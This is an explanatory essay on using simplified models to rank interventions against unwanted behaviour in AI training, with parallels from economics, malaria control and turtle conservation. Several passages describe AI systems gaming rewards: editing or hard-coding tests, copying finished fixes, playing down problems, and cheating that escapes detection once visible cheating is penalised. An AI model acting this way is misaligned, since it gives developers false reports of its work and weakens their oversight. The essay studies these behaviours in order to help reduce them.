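# Using simplified models to find out what matters most in AI training and deployment

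## What a simplified model of AI training is asked to do

A simplified model of AI training is a small set of equations, or a short simulation, that describes how an AI system's behaviour changes during training. The real system has billions of adjustable numbers and learns from a vast amount of data. The simplified model keeps only a handful of quantities, such as how common a behaviour is at the start and how much more reward it earns than other behaviours. Physicists and economists have long used such models and often call them toy models. Engineers also call the AI system itself a model, as in "language model".

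AI safety researchers use simplified models mainly to understand unwanted behaviour that training itself produces. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives everyday examples, in which AI systems raise their scores by writing the expected answers to test cases directly into their code, training on the test data, or playing down problems in their work. To reduce this behaviour, developers could repair the tests, filter the data, or stop training earlier, but they rarely have the time or money to try everything. A simplified model might help them decide what to try first.

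### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the network to predict large amounts of existing text. They then commonly apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure grades the attempts.

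The rule stored in the weights, which gives each possible response a probability, is the policy. One complete attempt at a task during training is a rollout. It may be a single reply or, for a system that works with software tools, a long series of commands and edits. The score that a rollout receives is its reward. In each round, the training program samples a batch of rollouts from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that rollouts like the high-scoring ones become more likely and rollouts like the low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on this stage of training, reduces the usual methods to one line:

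Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, Δθ for the change to them, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy produces response a in situation s. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that response more likely. The number Ψ measures how good the response was. The weights move along the gradient when Ψ is positive and the opposite way when it is negative. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate Ψ, and they often measure it against the average, so that a rollout gets credit for doing better than the others. In *Coding or Cheating?*, an investigation of AI systems that write software, Gui (2026) points out that a system learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails. When every rollout has the same score, a Ψ measured against the average is zero, so the weights don't move.

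The formula contains no term for why a response scored well, which matters a good deal in software work. In the usual setup, which Gui describes, a developer takes a real bug from a public software project, gives the coding model the code from before the repair, runs hidden tests on the result, and rewards the model if the tests pass. But passing the tests only approximates a correct repair. The model can also pass by altering the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, or finding the finished repair in the files. Training reinforces those rollouts just as it reinforces real solutions.

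Suppose a coding model makes 100 attempts at such tasks and cheats in 5 of them. Suppose cheating passes the tests 80% of the time, while honest work passes 40% of the time because the tasks are fairly hard. Then 38 honest attempts and 4 cheating ones pass. Cheating made up 5% of all attempts, but it makes up nearly 10% of those that passed, which are the ones the update makes more likely. Cheating will probably become a little more common with each batch, unless honest attempts improve fast enough to catch up. This example is already a simplified model of training, even without equations.

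A trait is any property that a rollout can have or lack, such as cheating on the tests. Researchers worry more about another trait, reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. A system can have either of these traits without the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a fixed habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, which cheats without any reasoning about reward. A reward-seeker may do honest work for as long as it believes that honest work scores best. The paper also gives an example of reward-seeking, in which a language model late in its training answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, because the request came with a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones.

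How a policy earns its reward matters because two policies that earn the same reward in training can behave differently out of distribution, that is, in situations unlike those of training. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, running right and looking for the coin earned the same reward, so the scores could not distinguish the two policies. They behave differently once the coin is moved. A coding model that has learned to satisfy tests is in much the same position when a customer gives it work that has no tests.

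### Predicting, explaining and ranking

A developer who is about to train the coding model may want to predict what fraction of its rollouts will cheat when training ends. To get the answer from a simplified model, she needs roughly the right equations and good numbers for this system. Small errors can grow, since each batch of rollouts comes from the policy that the last batch produced. The research group Geodesic has used a toy model to illustrate "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the solution a system learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to explore first. Tests of existing systems do not provide this prediction. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has made such tests its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

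She may want an explanation instead. Suppose cheating rose during training from one rollout in twenty to one in two. The simplified model's explanation is that cheating rollouts passed more often than honest ones, so the updates reinforced them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is about this kind of explanation, namely why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures drive the change. But a correct explanation can leave the developer with little idea of what to do. Cheating spread because some of it was there at the start and because it passed more often than honest work. Removing either condition completely would have prevented the spread, but she can't do that. She needs to know whether halving the initial amount of cheating would help more than halving its advantage in pass rate.

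Answering that question means ranking the possible changes by how much each would alter the outcome. A ranking is in one respect easier to get right than a prediction, because only the order has to be right. The developer might try every plausible set of numbers in her simplified model and find that the final share of cheating ranges from 5% to 90%. That range is too wide to be a useful forecast. But if repairing the tests lowered the share more than cleaning up the initial data did in every case, she has a reason to start with the tests.

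In another respect, a ranking is harder than a forecast, because it requires claims about the effects of changes that the developer has not yet made. A trend line through the cheating rates of past systems might predict the next system's rate fairly well without any account of causes. But if nobody repaired the tests for any of those past systems, the line gives no information about what repairing them would do. Good forecasts therefore don't guarantee a correct ranking, and they may not be necessary for one.

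### Parameters, levers and structural assumptions

The outcome of a simplified model is the quantity the developer wants to change. In the coding story, it is the share of rollouts at the end of training that cheat. A parameter is a quantity in the simplified model that the modeller can set to different values. (Engineers also call a network's weights its parameters, in a different sense.) The coding story has at least two parameters, the starting share and the reward gap. The starting share is the fraction of rollouts that show the trait before reinforcement learning begins, which is one in twenty in the story. The reward gap is the average reward of rollouts with the trait minus the average reward of those without it. If a pass earns one point and a failure earns none, the gap in the story is 0.4 points.

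A lever is something that a developer can change in the real system and that the simplified model represents by one or more parameters. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training AI agents across a mixture of tasks, gives a real example. In early experiments, the developers noticed that their systems were copying fixes from a project's stored history or from spare copies of its code. They removed that material from the training environments and protected the test files against tampering. In the coding story, this lever would lower the reward gap, because an attempt to cheat would earn no reward if it found nothing to copy.

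Other levers are harder to match to a parameter. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data about beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, into a much broader set of training data. The resulting language model improved on dozens of evaluations, including ones for deception and for cheating on rewards. A modeller could represent this as a smaller starting share, a smaller reward gap, or a parameter that the coding story lacks, such as how far learning in one training environment changes behaviour in another. The ranking may depend on this choice. Some parameters also don't correspond to any lever. For example, the speed at which a coding model gets better at honest programming is surely important, but developers can't set it directly.

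Besides its parameters, a simplified model has structural assumptions, which are choices about the form of its equations. *Physics of RL*, a post that presents a toy model of when reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers, is unusually open about its structural assumptions. The toy model classifies every rollout as either reward-seeking or not, and it simply adds up the influences of different training environments. It also assumes that an AI that practices a task without thinking about reward gets no better at doing the task while thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* calls such assumptions "strong and unrealistic".

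The coding story also sorts rollouts into two kinds, but there is evidence against this. Gui found that coding models typically begin with an honest attempt and look for the finished answer once that attempt stalls, and that they do this far more on hard problems than on easy ones. A single rollout can therefore be honest at first and dishonest later. The starting share will also vary with the difficulty of the tasks, so a single number can't represent it accurately. Changing that number would fix neither problem; the modeller would have to write a different model. Structural assumptions are therefore harder to deal with than uncertain numbers, because a computer can try all the plausible values of a parameter in an afternoon, but nobody has a list of all the plausible forms of the equations.

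### Sensitivity analysis, and why developers cannot do it on the real thing

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's outcome depends on its inputs. A widely used definition, which the STEPS Centre's *Methods Vignettes* take from a 2000 work by Saltelli, covers how the variation in a model's output divides among different sources of variation and how the model depends on "the information fed into it". One recognised use of the method is ranking inputs. The online guide *Sensitivity Analysis* calls this factor prioritization and describes it as finding the uncertain inputs that most affect the output's variability.

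A developer may use a simplified model to decide what to measure or what to change, and the inputs that matter most can differ between the two. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses a very simple model of the cost of a training run. It divides the number of calculations in the run by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplies by the chip's hourly price. For reinforcement learning, it assumes that chips reach between 5 and 20 per cent of their top speed and cost between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. Uncertainty about speed can therefore change the estimate by a factor of four, and uncertainty about price only by a factor of two. Yet a one per cent fall in speed has almost the same effect on the cost as a one per cent rise in price, so speed ranks higher only because its value is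 less certain. Someone deciding what to measure should care about that uncertainty, which sensitivity indices capture. Someone deciding what to change should care more about how strongly the outcome responds to each input, which is measured by elasticities.

Full-scale training runs are too expensive for developers to vary their inputs experimentally, though this would be better than using a simplified model. Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. To study ten inputs by changing one at a time, a developer would need eleven runs, including one with nothing changed. Even at $100 million each, these would cost more than a billion dollars, and they would miss any two changes that work only in combination. Testing every combination, with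 two settings per input, would take 1,024 runs.

There are also too few existing systems to learn from. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first in Epoch AI's records to take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and Epoch projects only about thirty notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027. These models differ in size, data and method all at once, so they can't be treated as repeated trials of one experiment. *Physics of RL* argues that testing a toy model against existing runs would be "hopelessly difficult", because nobody could study any single assumption carefully.

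Developers can run many small experiments. They can repeat the reinforcement learning without repeating the whole training run, and final training runs take up only a minority of what companies spend on computing for research and development, according to the title of Epoch AI's cost study. But a developer who relies on small experiments must assume that whatever mattered most in the small system also matters most in the large one, and she has usually not tested that assumption at full scale.

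*Physics of RL* ends with a conjecture about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. If alignment can ever become an exact science, the paper argues, it will be because most of the fine detail of training has little effect on the result, which depends instead on a few large-scale quantities. The paper warns readers not to take the details of its toy model too seriously, but still uses the model to form a hypothesis about one lever, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Many people in the field now reason this way, but it is fair to doubt whether developers can learn which levers matter most from a model that they know is false and that cannot forecast what a given AI system will do.

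## Deciding whether a false model can answer the question

Statisticians, economists and philosophers have all defended using models they know to be false. They had different uses in mind, though, and a model good enough for one use may be no good for another. A developer who wants to rank levers has to work out which of these defences, if any, applies to her case.

### What a false model might be good for

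The best-known defence of using a false model is the statistician George Box's slogan, "All models are wrong, but some are useful". SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) traces its beginnings to a 1976 paper and the full wording to a 1978 conference paper. In the 1976 paper, transcribed in *All models are wrong, but some are useful* (2024), Box told scientists to be alert to what is "importantly wrong" and not to worry about mice "when there are tigers abroad".

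Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, gives the example of the gas law PV = RT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and its form is informative because it comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box thought we need only ask whether such a model is illuminating and useful, not whether it is true. Much of the paper explains how to fit a model to data, look at the gaps between the data and the model's values, and change the model wherever the gaps show a pattern. Box's wrong models are therefore repeatedly checked against measurements, and a developer with only one or two comparable training runs can't do much of that checking.

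The economist Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in a 1953 essay on method, arguing that important theories will have "wildly inaccurate" assumptions. A theory is important if it explains much by little, and it can do so only by leaving out most of the circumstances. He added that unrealistic assumptions don't guarantee an important theory. He thought an assumption should be judged by whether it is a good enough approximation for the purpose, which we can learn only by seeing whether the theory predicts accurately. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather. The air pressure is the same for both, so measuring it would not have shown when the formula works.

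Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, considers Friedman's essay ambiguous and inconsistent enough that readers can draw several different positions from it. On the plainest reading, Friedman excuses false assumptions only if the predictions are accurate, which gives little support to a developer whose model cannot forecast. But he also wrote that economics should predict "the consequences of changes in circumstances", and a ranking of levers is a prediction of that kind. By his standard, the developer should test how well her model predicts the effects of changes, rather than the level of cheating.

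Three philosophers of science have defended the use of falsehoods in explanation or understanding. Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), holds that an explanation should contain only factors that make a difference to what it explains. For him, a good idealisation is a false statement about something that makes no difference. For example, a common derivation of the relation between a gas's pressure and volume assumes that the molecules never collide. Real molecules collide constantly, but the collisions make no difference to the relation, and assuming there are none is a way of conveying this.

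Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), argues that scientific understanding can rest permanently on falsehoods. She calls these felicitous falsehoods. They draw attention to a feature that the model shares with the world, and they are acceptable when their distance from the truth is negligible for the purpose at hand. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), is more permissive than Strevens. She thinks scientists often leave out causes that do make a difference, and are right to, because they are studying one of many causal patterns in the same system.

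Strevens and Potochnik would give the developer different advice. On Potochnik's view, a model of cheating could omit something that has a large effect on cheating and still improve the developer's understanding of how rewards spread it. But she would be unwise to choose a lever based on that understanding, because the omitted cause might reverse the ranking of the levers. Strevens's standard is closer to what she needs, provided she is explaining that ranking and not the amount of cheating. The model could then omit a factor that doubles the amount of cheating, as long as the ranking stayed the same.

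### The argument for ranking with a false model

The argument is roughly that a developer choosing between interventions needs to know how their effects rank, not the level of the outcome. On this argument, the ranking depends on the factors the model keeps and the omitted factors do not change it, so she can use the model to choose even if its forecasts are worthless.

A developer often needs to know only the order of the levers. If they cost about the same and she is certain to use one, she can take the best. But if she is deciding whether to release the system at all, she needs the level, because a final cheating share of 1% and one of 60% call for different decisions, whichever lever is best. If the costs differ, she also needs to know how much more the expensive lever achieves.

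A modeller cannot learn from the model whether the order of the levers depends on the factors it keeps, because that is a fact about training. If she keeps only the starting share and the reward gap, she has assumed that every lever worth considering works through one of them. If the best lever is actually to teach the coding model more honest programming before reinforcement learning begins, her ranking will leave it out. The factors she does keep must also work as the model describes. In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden discusses Mäki's view of models, in which the modeller seals off a few causes from all the others. On this view, the sealing-off can be a fiction, but the assumptions about how those few causes operate need to be true.

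The remaining claim, that the omitted factors do not change the order, is the hardest part of the argument to defend. A little algebra gives a condition under which it is certainly true.

### A condition for getting the order right

Let x stand for the settings of all the levers, m(x) for the outcome in the simple model, z for everything that the model omits, and Y for the true outcome. Suppose that

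Y = g(m(x), z)

where g is some function that always increases when m increases, and suppose that the levers leave z alone. Now take any two settings of the levers, x and x′, for which the model gives m(x) > m(x′). Since z is the same in both cases and g increases with m,

g(m(x), z) > g(m(x′), z)

so the true outcome is also higher at x than at x′. The modeller doesn't need to know g or z to rely on this. And because x covers all the levers at once, the result holds for any set of changes and not just for single ones.

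In this example with invented numbers, the outcome is again the final share of cheating, and the true share is z times the square of the model's share.

| Change | Model's forecast | True share if z = 1 | True share if z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| Clean the initial data | 45% | 20% | 10% |
| Repair the tests | 30% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 20% | 4% | 2% |

Every forecast is wrong, and the last is too high by a factor of five or ten, but the order is the same in every column.

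The model can still get the relative sizes of the effects wrong. In the model, repairing the tests reduces cheating by 30 percentage points and cleaning the data reduces it by 15, so the repair does twice as much, but the true ratio is only about 1.7. If the repair costs 1.8 times as much as the cleaning, it is better value for money according to the model, when in fact the cleaning is. A developer with a fixed budget can avoid this problem by comparing only packages of changes that cost the same, since the condition covers any package.

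For very small changes she can compare sizes too. The true effect of a small change in lever i is

∂Y/∂xᵢ = (∂g/∂m) · (∂m/∂xᵢ)

The factor ∂g/∂m is the same for every lever, so if it isn't zero, the ratio of any two levers' effects is the same in the model as in reality.

The condition is strict because it requires all the levers to act through the single number m. Suppose cheating starts at 1% of rollouts and doubles in each stage of training. One lever halves the starting share, and another lowers the growth factor from 2 to 1.5. After one stage, cheating is at 1% with the first lever and 1.5% with the second, so halving the start is better. After four stages, the figures are 8% and about 5%, so slowing the growth is better. Neither lever changes the number of stages, but a one-stage model ranks the levers in the wrong order for a four-stage run, so the modeller can't leave out the length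 of the run.

The most general condition is that, across all the settings the developer might choose, the true outcome rises whenever m rises and stays the same whenever m stays the same. The model orders every set of changes correctly if and only if this condition holds. A lever may have side effects on z, as long as they never break this pattern. Someone comparing only two levers needs a weaker condition, because the model only has to get that one comparison right.

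### A lever that changes what the model leaves out

The requirement that levers not change z is easy to violate in AI training. Suppose the developer cares about cheating that her checks miss, because it reaches customers. Let m be the share of rollouts that cheat and z the fraction of those that the checks miss. The true outcome is then Y = m × z, which does increase with m. In the next table, also invented, the first three columns of figures are numbers of rollouts out of every 100.

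| Lever | Visible cheating | Missed cheating (Y) | All cheating (m) | Fraction missed (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Repair the tests | 9 | 3 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Penalise visible cheating | 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.875 |

The penalty is worse than doing nothing by the measure the developer cares about. A model that tracks only the total amount of cheating still ranks it first, because the penalty reduces the number of rollouts with cheating from 20 to 8.

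The penalty removes cheating that the checks can detect, so the cheating that remains is mostly the kind they can't, even if no rollout's cheating has become harder to detect. This effect alone would have left missed cheating at 5 rollouts and made the penalty useless. But in the example, training also reinforces methods of cheating that escape the penalty, so missed cheating grows from 5 rollouts to 7. The model would give the wrong order even if its equations for total cheating were perfect.

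Friedman's essay contains a similar case from economics, in which a false assumption that he considered harmless for one policy was badly misleading for another. He expected that treating cigarette companies as perfect competitors, firms too small to influence the price, would give broadly correct results for the effect of a higher cigarette tax on retail prices. Under the price controls of the Second World War, the same assumption would have implied a fall in production, because costs were rising while the legal price stayed fixed. Production in fact rose substantially. Friedman attributed this to each company's desire to protect its market share and the prestige of its brand, which perfect competitors would have no reason to do.

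The developer can fix her model by giving visible and hidden cheating separate equations. More generally, she can drop a factor with an enormous effect on the outcome if no lever changes it and it doesn't affect which lever is better, but she has to keep a factor with a modest effect if one of the levers would change it a lot. The usual advice to keep the largest causes is therefore not quite right for ranking levers.

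### When the artificial assumptions produce the result

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2009), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, is not much troubled by unrealistic assumptions in themselves and thinks critics of economics have been unfair about them. A model can resemble one of Galileo's experiments, which removes every disturbance to see what one cause does by itself. Her objection is that economists seldom have enough general principles to derive a definite result from the cause alone. They fill the gap with detailed assumptions about an invented economy, such as exactly who trades what with whom. Unlike removing air from a tube, this adds something new instead of taking away a disturbance, so the result may come from the assumptions and not from the cause that the economists meant to isolate.

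George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, which Sugden examines at length, shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In the model, owners know the quality of their cars, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, and every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car on sale is therefore worth p/2 to its owner and 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. Since this is less than p, no cars are sold at any price. If neither side knows the quality of individual cars, trade still takes place. Akerlof seems to want readers to conclude that unequal information tends to reduce trade in real markets as well.

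But if buyers in this model valued cars at more than twice what the owners do, and had the money to pay, the average car on sale at price p would be worth more than p to them. Every car would then sell despite the unequal information. No cars sell at a multiple of 1.9, and all of them sell at 2.1. The collapse therefore depends on both unequal information and the size of the multiple, which Akerlof made up.

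Sugden describes the gap in general terms. Akerlof proved how unequal information affects trade when every other variable has the value that the model gives it. He wants to claim that something similar happens at other values, but that can't be deduced from the model. A ranking of levers has the same gap. The modeller has worked out the order for the values of z that she built in, perhaps without noticing, but the developer needs the order for the real values.

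In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill answered this by assuming that causes in society add up as forces do in physics. If they did, a lever would have the same effect whatever else was going on, and a ranking of levers found in one set of circumstances would hold in all of them. Sugden finds this implausible as a general truth about economics and thinks a modeller needs separate grounds for assuming it in each case. The assumption is no safer for training, where the benefit of halving the starting share can depend on the length of the run.

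A modeller can partly address Cartwright's objection by changing the artificial assumptions and checking whether the order changes. Richard Levins and William Wimsatt went further and looked for agreement between several false models. Models of AI training also have an advantage over models of an economy, because developers wrote the rule that updates the weights and know exactly what it is. This gives the modeller at least one general principle that she doesn't have to assume. But the rule describes changes in billions of weights. To describe changes in a trait, she has to add assumptions of her own, such as that every rollout is either honest or cheating, and Cartwright's objection applies to these added assumptions.

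### Credible worlds

In Sugden's own account, a good economic model is like a realistic novel, whose people and places are imaginary but could exist, rather than a stripped-down copy of the real world. People who have observed racial segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will reasonably expect to find it in Cleveland, since similar forces are probably at work there. Sugden thinks they can reason in the same way from an imaginary city, if that city is credible.

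His example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which needs only a board of 64 squares and two kinds of coin. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. Sharply separated districts emerge even when the required share is quite low. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result. Since real cities show similar patterns, he considers it at least credible that the causes are similar too.

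Sugden thinks a model's credibility depends partly on whether its assumptions fit together. A model in which people calculate brilliantly in one equation and follow crude rules of thumb in the next is like a novel whose hero acts out of character. The assumptions should also fit what people know about real causes. A model in which cheating rollouts become more common because they score better meets this second standard reasonably well, since training does reinforce whatever scores well. It would be less credible if it treated the AI system as planning carefully in some environments and acting from habit in others, with no reason for the difference.

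This is a partial answer to Cartwright, because it gives a reason to take seriously a conclusion that the model cannot prove. Sugden admits that his account of credibility is far from complete, and he does not claim to have justified inferring from the imaginary world to the real one. Some critics think he has overstated what Schelling achieved. In *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, Sugden (2023) reports their view that the coin model offers only a potential explanation, by showing that segregation could arise without strong prejudice. He replies that Schelling must at least have meant that the explanation may be true of real cities, and that readers should consider investigating whether it is.

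Even if Sugden is right, a model's credibility isn't enough to justify a ranking. He infers from Schelling's model that the extent of segregation does not depend on how strong people's preferences are. If so, a campaign to soften those preferences would barely reduce segregation unless it removed them altogether. But Schelling's model leaves out house prices and mortgage lenders, so it can't show whether preferences matter more or less than those do. Credible models can also produce different rankings. A one-stage training run is as credible as a four-stage run, but reducing the starting share worked better in one and slowing the growth worked better in the other.

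Credibility also doesn't identify which assumptions could make a model's answer wrong. Sugden sees no reason to object to the 50% extra that Akerlof's buyers are willing to pay. He compares it to a novelist's decision to make a middle-aged Englishman 48 years old and have him live in Ipswich. That is a fair description of how credible the number is, but trade collapses only if the number is below 100%.

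### Judging usefulness before the result is known

Another complaint against the slogan that some wrong models are useful is that people find out which ones only afterwards. They can call a model useful if its advice works, and excuse it if the advice fails by saying that all models are wrong. Friedman is open to this complaint. Years after the war, he wrote that the failure of the competitive model under wartime controls "would doubtless have been recognized before the event", but he named nobody who had recognised it. He also believed that the ability to judge when a model applies can't be taught and comes only with experience, which isn't much help in a field as young as AI safety.

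Box's better answer is that modellers who know their subject can allow in advance for the departures that matter most. In business and economics, for instance, they often work with measurements taken one after another, and they should expect, before seeing any data, that the errors in neighbouring measurements will be related. A developer who is ranking levers can similarly list the omitted quantities that each lever would probably change, and ask whether any of them would alter which lever is better. She would have caught the problem with the penalty this way, because punishing visible cheating fairly obviously affects how much of the remaining cheating is visible. The list will never be complete, though, and she is most likely to miss side effects that nobody has seen before.

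She should also write down the order before the training run. Sugden says that economists act in bad faith when they present a model as an explanation of real events, but call it a mere exercise in front of an audience that knows the evidence. A safety researcher does much the same thing if she recommends a lever because of a toy model and then, when the lever fails, says the model was only a toy. Committing to the order in advance makes this harder to do. It works best with several levers, because a random guess would put two levers in the right order half the time, but four levers only once in 24 tries.

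## Two earlier cases in which a simple model ranked the levers

Public health officials and conservationists used crude models to rank levers long before AI developers had the same problem. Two of their models, one of malaria and one of a sea turtle population, influenced decisions, and enough time has passed to judge their rankings.

### Malaria and the lifespan of a mosquito

Ronald Ross, who demonstrated in 1897 that mosquitoes transmit malaria, published his first mathematical model of its spread in 1908. He concluded that a country could end transmission by keeping the number of mosquitoes per person below a critical level, without killing them all. His theory focused on destroying larvae in the water where mosquitoes breed. George Macdonald resumed this mathematical work in 1950. By then, one spraying of the insecticide DDT on the inside walls of houses could kill adult mosquitoes for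 months.

Smith, Battle and colleagues (2012), in *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control*, describe the Ross–Macdonald model as a family of models that share a set of simplifying assumptions. There is only one species of mosquito, its bites fall evenly and at random on the human population, and old mosquitoes are no more likely to die than young ones. None of this is quite true. The part of the theory that concerns mosquitoes comes down to one quantity, vectorial capacity, which is the number of potentially infectious bites that eventually result from all the mosquitoes biting one fully infectious person on one day:

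V = m a² pⁿ / (−ln p)

Here m is the number of mosquitoes per person, a is the number of times a mosquito bites a human each day, and p is the probability that a mosquito survives a day. The parasite needs n days to develop inside the mosquito before a bite can pass it on. In one day, an infectious person receives ma bites. A fraction pⁿ of those mosquitoes survive the n days. The survivors then live for another 1/(−ln p) days on average and bite a times a day. Multiplying ma, pⁿ and a/(−ln p) gives the formula.

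The elasticity of V, its percentage change for a one per cent change in a parameter, is 1 for m and 2 for a, since a appears squared. For p it is

(p/V) · (∂V/∂p) = n + 1/(−ln p)

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, this is 10 + 9.5, or about 19.5. Elasticities describe only small changes, so larger ones have to be calculated with the formula itself. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the fraction of mosquitoes that outlive the parasite's development drops from 35% to 11%, and the survivors' average remaining life drops from 9.5 days to 4.5. Together these changes cut V about sevenfold. A programme that destroys larvae would have to reduce the number of mosquitoes by 85% to achieve the same effect.

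But the gap between 19.5 and 2 is partly an effect of the units. When 90% of mosquitoes survive each day, losing 1% of the survivors means about 9% more deaths. In *Vectorial capacity and vector control*, Brady, Godfray and colleagues (2016) instead use the death rate g = −ln p. Its elasticity in Macdonald's formula has size 1 + gn, or about 2.05 for the same mosquitoes, so by this measure killing adults is only slightly more effective than preventing bites. The difference is larger for large changes. Doubling daily deaths from 10% to 20% cuts V sevenfold, as above, while halving the biting rate cuts it fourfold and halving the number of mosquitoes cuts it twofold.

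Brady and colleagues also added two effects that Macdonald had missed: killing adults leaves fewer mosquitoes to bite and fewer to lay eggs. With these included, the elasticity is about 4 for the death rate, 3 for the overall feeding rate and 1 for mosquito density. Macdonald's ranking therefore stayed the same after a change of units and a better model, but the gap between the death rate and the other factors changed.

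The ranking gave a reason to spray houses, because a mosquito that rests on a treated wall after feeding may die before its parasites mature. But Macdonald published this point in 1952, after the first DDT programmes had succeeded. According to Smith and colleagues, his analysis explained why the programmes worked. That agreement supports the model, but less strongly than a correct prediction would have. A study comparing the theory's predictions with DDT's actual effects on malaria came only in 1969.

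### What the eradication programme did and did not achieve

The World Health Organization's Global Malaria Eradication Programme ran from 1955 to 1969 and relied mainly on spraying houses. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) lists Macdonald's model among the arguments that helped win support for the programme, alongside economic and political ones. The programme greatly reduced the area of the world with malaria, and Spain, Bulgaria, Taiwan and Romania were among the places certified free of the disease while it ran. *The Global Health System* reports considerable success in 25 countries, most of them relatively rich or islands.

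Most of the gains came where malaria control was already working well, so spraying can't account for all of them. The programme left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start. Elsewhere malaria sometimes returned, most famously in Sri Lanka in 1968 and 1969, after officials there failed to respond to four years of worsening figures. In 1969, the World Health Assembly accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria in the near future.

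Some of these failures have little to do with the ranking. The United States, which had provided more than 85% of the programme's special fund, stopped contributing in 1963, and no model of mosquitoes could have accounted for that. A more relevant problem is that malaria dies out only if each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. Macdonald's elasticities were a good reason to think that killing adult mosquitoes would reduce transmission more than the alternatives, but they could not show that it would reduce transmission below that level.

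The programme also treated the ranking as a reason to drop everything else. It abandoned the draining of marshes and the prevention of bites, and at first it considered even antimalarial drugs redundant. Brady and colleagues show with simple algebra why this was risky. Suppose one species of mosquito contributes V₁ to total vectorial capacity and spraying eliminates it completely, while a second species contributes V₂ and spraying does not affect it, perhaps because it rests outdoors. The total then falls by a factor of

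(V₁ + V₂) / V₂ = 1 + V₁/V₂

If the two species contribute equally, perfect spraying can only halve transmission. A district that needs a fivefold cut must also act against the second species, for example by destroying 60% of its larvae, even though larval control came last in Macdonald's ranking.

Spraying can also create this situation, because the mosquitoes that survive to breed are those that resist or avoid the insecticide. Resistance to DDT appeared in Greece in 1951, four years before the programme began. The programme's supporters knew about the resistance and took it as a reason to hurry. In the previous section's terms, the lever changed something that the model left out, much as a penalty for visible cheating changes how much of the remaining cheating is hidden.

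Brady and colleagues still expect killing adult mosquitoes to be an important part of most campaigns, and perhaps the most important. But they object that health officials choose between programmes with budgets, and equal percentage changes in two parameters may not cost the same. They cite evidence that destroying larvae reduces transmission about as much as bed nets or spraying for a similar cost, whereas elasticities of 4 and 1 suggest a large difference. More recent models use parameters closer to what officials can control. *Modelling the impact of different intervention packages for malaria control*, which allows for insecticide resistance, estimates that a 10% increase in bed-net coverage lowers the average number of new cases per case by 6%.

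### Loggerhead turtles, eggs and trawl nets

In the 1980s, nearly all efforts to save sea turtles went into protecting eggs on beaches, where people could easily find and guard the nests. Crouse, Crowder and Caswell (1987), in *A Stage-Based Population Model for Loggerhead Sea Turtles and Implications for Conservation*, asked whether this could save the threatened loggerheads of the southeastern United States. They divided the turtles' lives into seven stages. For each stage, they estimated how many eggs a female lays in a year, what fraction of turtles survive the year and stay in the stage, and what fraction survive and move to the next. They arranged these numbers in a matrix, a grid used to calculate next year's count of turtles in each stage from this year's. If the numbers in the matrix stay fixed, the population eventually changes by the same factor every year.

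That factor was 0.945, a decline of 5.5% a year. Even if every egg and hatchling survived its first year, the population in the model still shrank by 3.5% a year. Raising the annual survival of large juveniles (roughly 8 to 15 years old) from 67.6% to 77% was enough to stop the decline. The other stages that could stop the decline on their own needed larger percentage improvements.

Much as with mosquitoes, this is because the important rate applies repeatedly. A turtle passes through its first year once, so raising survival in that year from 67% to 100% multiplies the number of one-year-olds by about 1.5. It spends eight years as a large juvenile, so a 14% improvement in annual survival multiplies the number that get through the stage by 1.14⁸, or nearly three. The ranking depends mostly on this repetition, not on the exact survival rates.

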